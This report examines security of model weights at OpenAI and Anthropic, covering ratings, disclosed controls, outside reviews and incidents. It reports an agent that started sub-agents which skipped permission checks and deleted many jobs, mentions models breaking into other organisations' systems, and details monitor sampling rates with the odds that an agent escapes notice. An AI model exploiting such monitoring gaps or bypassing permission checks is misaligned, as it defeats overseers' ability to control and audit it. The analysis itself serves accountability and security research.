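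A developer could ease much of the worry about revealing secrets by publishing test results without the details. It might report that outside testers tried six times to copy the weights, by three routes, and that analysts stopped every attempt before 1 per cent of the file had been transferred. Customers would learn far more from such a report than from a certificate, and it would be of very little use to an intruder. If some of the attempts succeeded, the developer could fix the gaps, repeat the tests and then publish both sets of results.

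Under the Illinois law and the White House accord, the developer picks its own auditor and can look for a lenient one. A draft federal bill described by DLA Piper (2026) would have the government license and oversee auditors, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme. Developers could still choose the most lenient licensed firm, but the government could revoke the licence of a firm that passed a developer whose weights later proved easy to steal.

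## What is known about security at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. That is at least one level below SL4, which RAND designed to stop the ordinary operations of leading states. If the report is right, neither company is ready for the intruders with the strongest reasons to steal its weights. Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that it was not. OpenAI's reply described its defences only in general terms.

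### The ratings and the replies

The Financial Times attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a story carried by Daily Sabah that it could not independently verify the report. In a later Reuters story, Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company limits what it discloses about its security so as not to help attackers. Neither RAND nor OpenAI answered Reuters' messages. The public therefore doesn't know when the reviewers did this work, what evidence they used or which measures they thought the companies lacked.

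Two former White House officials criticised the companies by name. One of them, Brianna Rosen, has studied both companies' security and is research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thinks reaching a higher level would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* reports her warning that this would slow the companies' work and make them less competitive. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with them.

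Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, put more of the responsibility on the companies, saying they could do much more and "should frankly be required to" do so. Both women could be right about different measures. A company can read its own alerts and list every copy of its weights without a classified briefing, but it will struggle to recognise a trained foreign agent among its job applicants unless the government helps.

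Anthropic said that defending against advanced state hackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter requiring government and industry to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). In these accounts, neither company claimed to have reached a higher security level.

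The report came two days after the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. A thief who wanted such a discovery might not need the weights, because a mathematical method can fit in a few pages. A limit on outbound data that would delay a theft of weights for years would let those pages through in seconds. The companies have to protect research notes in other ways, mainly by controlling and recording who reads them.

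### What an outside rating can establish

Reviewers without access to a company's systems can still read what it publishes and interview former employees. This evidence is better for showing that a company falls short of a RAND security level than for confirming that it meets one. The levels are cumulative, so a company that lacks one measure is below the level, while confirming the level requires checking every measure. If former employees agreed that hundreds of people could copy the weights, for example, a reviewer could fairly conclude that the company was below SL3, which allows 20.

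Secrecy makes security at these companies hard to assess. A careful company may not disclose all its controls, so a reviewer who counts every undisclosed control as missing will rate it too low. Taking every published description at face value can also lead to a rating that is too high, because documented controls don't always work.

A single number also doesn't show how far a company falls short. A company described as "just below SL3" could lack one measure or ten, much as the old federal logging rule gave a zero to an agency that had met 98 per cent of the requirements. Nor does the number show which measures are missing, which would matter more to an intruder than how many are.

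Anthropic's point about access fairly challenges the exact rating but does little to weaken the conclusion about states. Better access might show that Anthropic fully meets SL3, but that is still one level below what RAND recommends against leading state groups. Anthropic's own account of its defences leads to the same conclusion.

### Anthropic's description of its own defences

Anthropic has its own scale of safeguards, AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose levels don't correspond one-to-one with RAND's. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in a May 2025 report. The security measures were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers and included limits on outgoing data, restrictions on the software that staff computers may run, a formal process for changes, and authorisation by two people. Anthropic warned that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

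The third version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect in February 2026. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of the company's own goals, and a requirement to publish risk reports. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 measures continue and that security must now cover insider threats as well. For the industry, Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic would therefore like every developer to be required to meet SL4, but it has not promised to meet it alone. That is understandable if the measures would slow it down while its rivals carried on, but it means the recommendation is not a description of Anthropic's own security.

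In April, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how new data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from either one whether the weights have become harder to steal.

Anthropic published its second risk report, which runs to 186 pages, in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises it. Anthropic wrote that its protections were aimed at cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or state hackers who can chain together several previously unknown flaws. This suggests that the insider protection in the February policy covers only less capable insiders. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop the attackers it had excluded.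 This is probably right, but Anthropic has no more access to its rivals' systems than RAND had to Anthropic's.

The report lists ten controls on the weights. Five govern who may act: two people must approve access to the weights, staff need hardware security keys, only authorised devices may connect, users of powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the network rejects powerful commands from unapproved locations. Four restrict what can run or move, through limits on outbound traffic, separate network zones, a list of permitted programs, and rules on where cloud storage may be located. The tenth is central monitoring for unusual activity.

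Several of these controls address failures in earlier cases. For example, the two organisations in CISA's 2026 comparison had no process for cancelling stolen sessions, and requiring a new login every hour limits how long an intruder can use one. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify the six. If the caveats were spread at random, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one applied to the monitoring or the outbound limits, the two controls that matter most here. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold these details, but without them a reader can't rely on any particular control on the list.

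### Gaps that came to light by accident

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats weight security as a safeguard against both thieves and Anthropic's own models. Much of the monitoring it describes covers the activity of models and agents that staff use inside the company. Two Claude models automatically monitor different shares of that activity.

| Internal use of Anthropic's models | Share that the monitors examine |
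|---|---|
| Reasoning of common agent programs | All |
| Actions with significant effects by common coding agents | 25% |
| Reasoning in requests that involve tools | 5% |
| Other requests that involve tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Software then filters out false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. If the monitor picks requests at random, an agent that makes ten requests has a 94 per cent chance of appearing in a 25 per cent sample, but only a 2 per cent chance in a 0.2 per cent sample. Even after 100 requests, a 0.2 per cent sample would miss the agent more than 80 per cent of the time. According to ai.rud.is, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models happened in the category sampled at 0.2 per cent.

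A more worrying gap in monitoring involved a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task there. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A thief copying files would not have stopped any jobs, and although other security logs might have recorded the copying, the AI monitoring would not have. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably block such agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

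Two other failures involved outside contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting switched off the filters for dangerous biological requests on about 133 million exchanges with contractors. The same setting switched off the record of what the filters would have caught, so Anthropic had no sign of the problem. Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. An independent alert for any log that stops arriving, like the one in the 2021 federal rule, might have exposed the problem within days.

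In the other failure, a few contractors exploited a flaw to steal an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, until someone outside the company tipped Anthropic off. Anthropic then contained the intrusion within 90 minutes and reported that nobody had taken weights or customer data. It had depended on an outsider to notice the intrusion, as Microsoft had depended on the State Department.

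Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing all this, since a less candid company with the same failures could have looked safer. So its longer list of known faults doesn't show that its security is worse than OpenAI's.

### Promises, reports and outside checks

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards as a model's dangerous abilities grow. The security controls in the 2025 version include continuous monitoring of security logs, responders on call at all hours and regular outside audits. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. In September, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the framework's Critical level for hacking ability. The pause suggests that OpenAI enforced its requirements to some extent, but it doesn't show whether Astra's weights are safe from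 theft by a state.

The next table separates what the companies have promised from what they report doing and what an outsider has checked.

| Statement | Promised, reported or verified |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will monitor its logs continuously, keep responders on call and hire outside auditors | Promised |
| OpenAI uses several layers of protection, including AI tools | Reported by OpenAI |
| Anthropic has ten controls on its weights, including central monitoring | Reported by Anthropic, with caveats on six withheld |
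| Anthropic's monitors examine samples of its internal AI use | Reported by Anthropic; partly tested by a METR employee |
| Outsiders review Anthropic's risk reports | Verified for one part of the August report |
| Anthropic's management of AI meets the standard ISO/IEC 42001 | Certified, according to Anthropic |
| Both companies are at or just below SL3 | Reported by unnamed people |

The METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI use. The employee found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. This is the most useful check in the table because somebody tried to evade the monitoring. But it tested how well Anthropic monitors its own AI, and a foreign intelligence service might never interact with that system.

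The review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more limited because it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers assessed the risk from misbehaving models, so they verified nothing about foreign hackers. METR expects different terms for future work, because Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators.

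Anthropic has made other changes that could lead to better checks. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request outside reviews, and the reviewers have needed its approval. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the incidents in which the company's models broke into other organisations' systems reflected "a failure of operational security" and announces plans for METR to review them independently. The certificate in the table covers how Anthropic governs its AI work. Anthropic calls such certificates independent validation of its risk frameworks, but they don't show whether analysts would stop a theft.

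### No confirmed theft, and why that proves little

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Earlier leaks of Meta and Mistral models differed because both companies had already given copies to outsiders. Later news has not changed this finding much. The December ratings estimate how well the companies could resist an attack and do not show that one succeeded, as newmoney's *Financial Times* notes.

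Chinese companies have gained from American models in ways that don't require stealing weights. Distillation, for example, needs only a model's answers. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. In its August report, Anthropic predicted that blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly would make theft more attractive. It also expected new data centres, run by providers with uneven security, to give thieves more ways in. The lack of recorded thefts while distillation was easier is therefore a poor guide to future risk.

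The record is also weak evidence about the past. For a theft to become public, the company has to detect it and then somebody has to disclose it. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model. If companies detect half of such thefts, and one in five of those becomes public, only 10 per cent of thefts would ever be known. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a theft has happened even though nobody has reported one:

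P(theft | no report) = 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28

The lack of any public report of a theft lowers the estimate only from 30 to 28 per cent. If 80 per cent of thefts became public, the estimate would fall to 8 per cent. All these figures are guesses, but the low disclosure rate behind the 28 per cent figure is plausible, because a company might well keep quiet about a theft and state laws would generally not require it to report one that injured nobody.

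On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that such a theft could wipe out America's lead in AI. The companies did not immediately comment, and no replies appear to be public.

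Answers to Khanna's letters would be more informative than a count of confirmed thefts, because they would include failed attempts and might reveal which defences had worked. However, they could cover only the attempts the companies had noticed. It would help if Khanna also asked who first noticed each attempt and how long the intruder had been inside. If outsiders had discovered most of the attempts, as happened with Anthropic's contractors, the companies would have good reason to think they had missed others.
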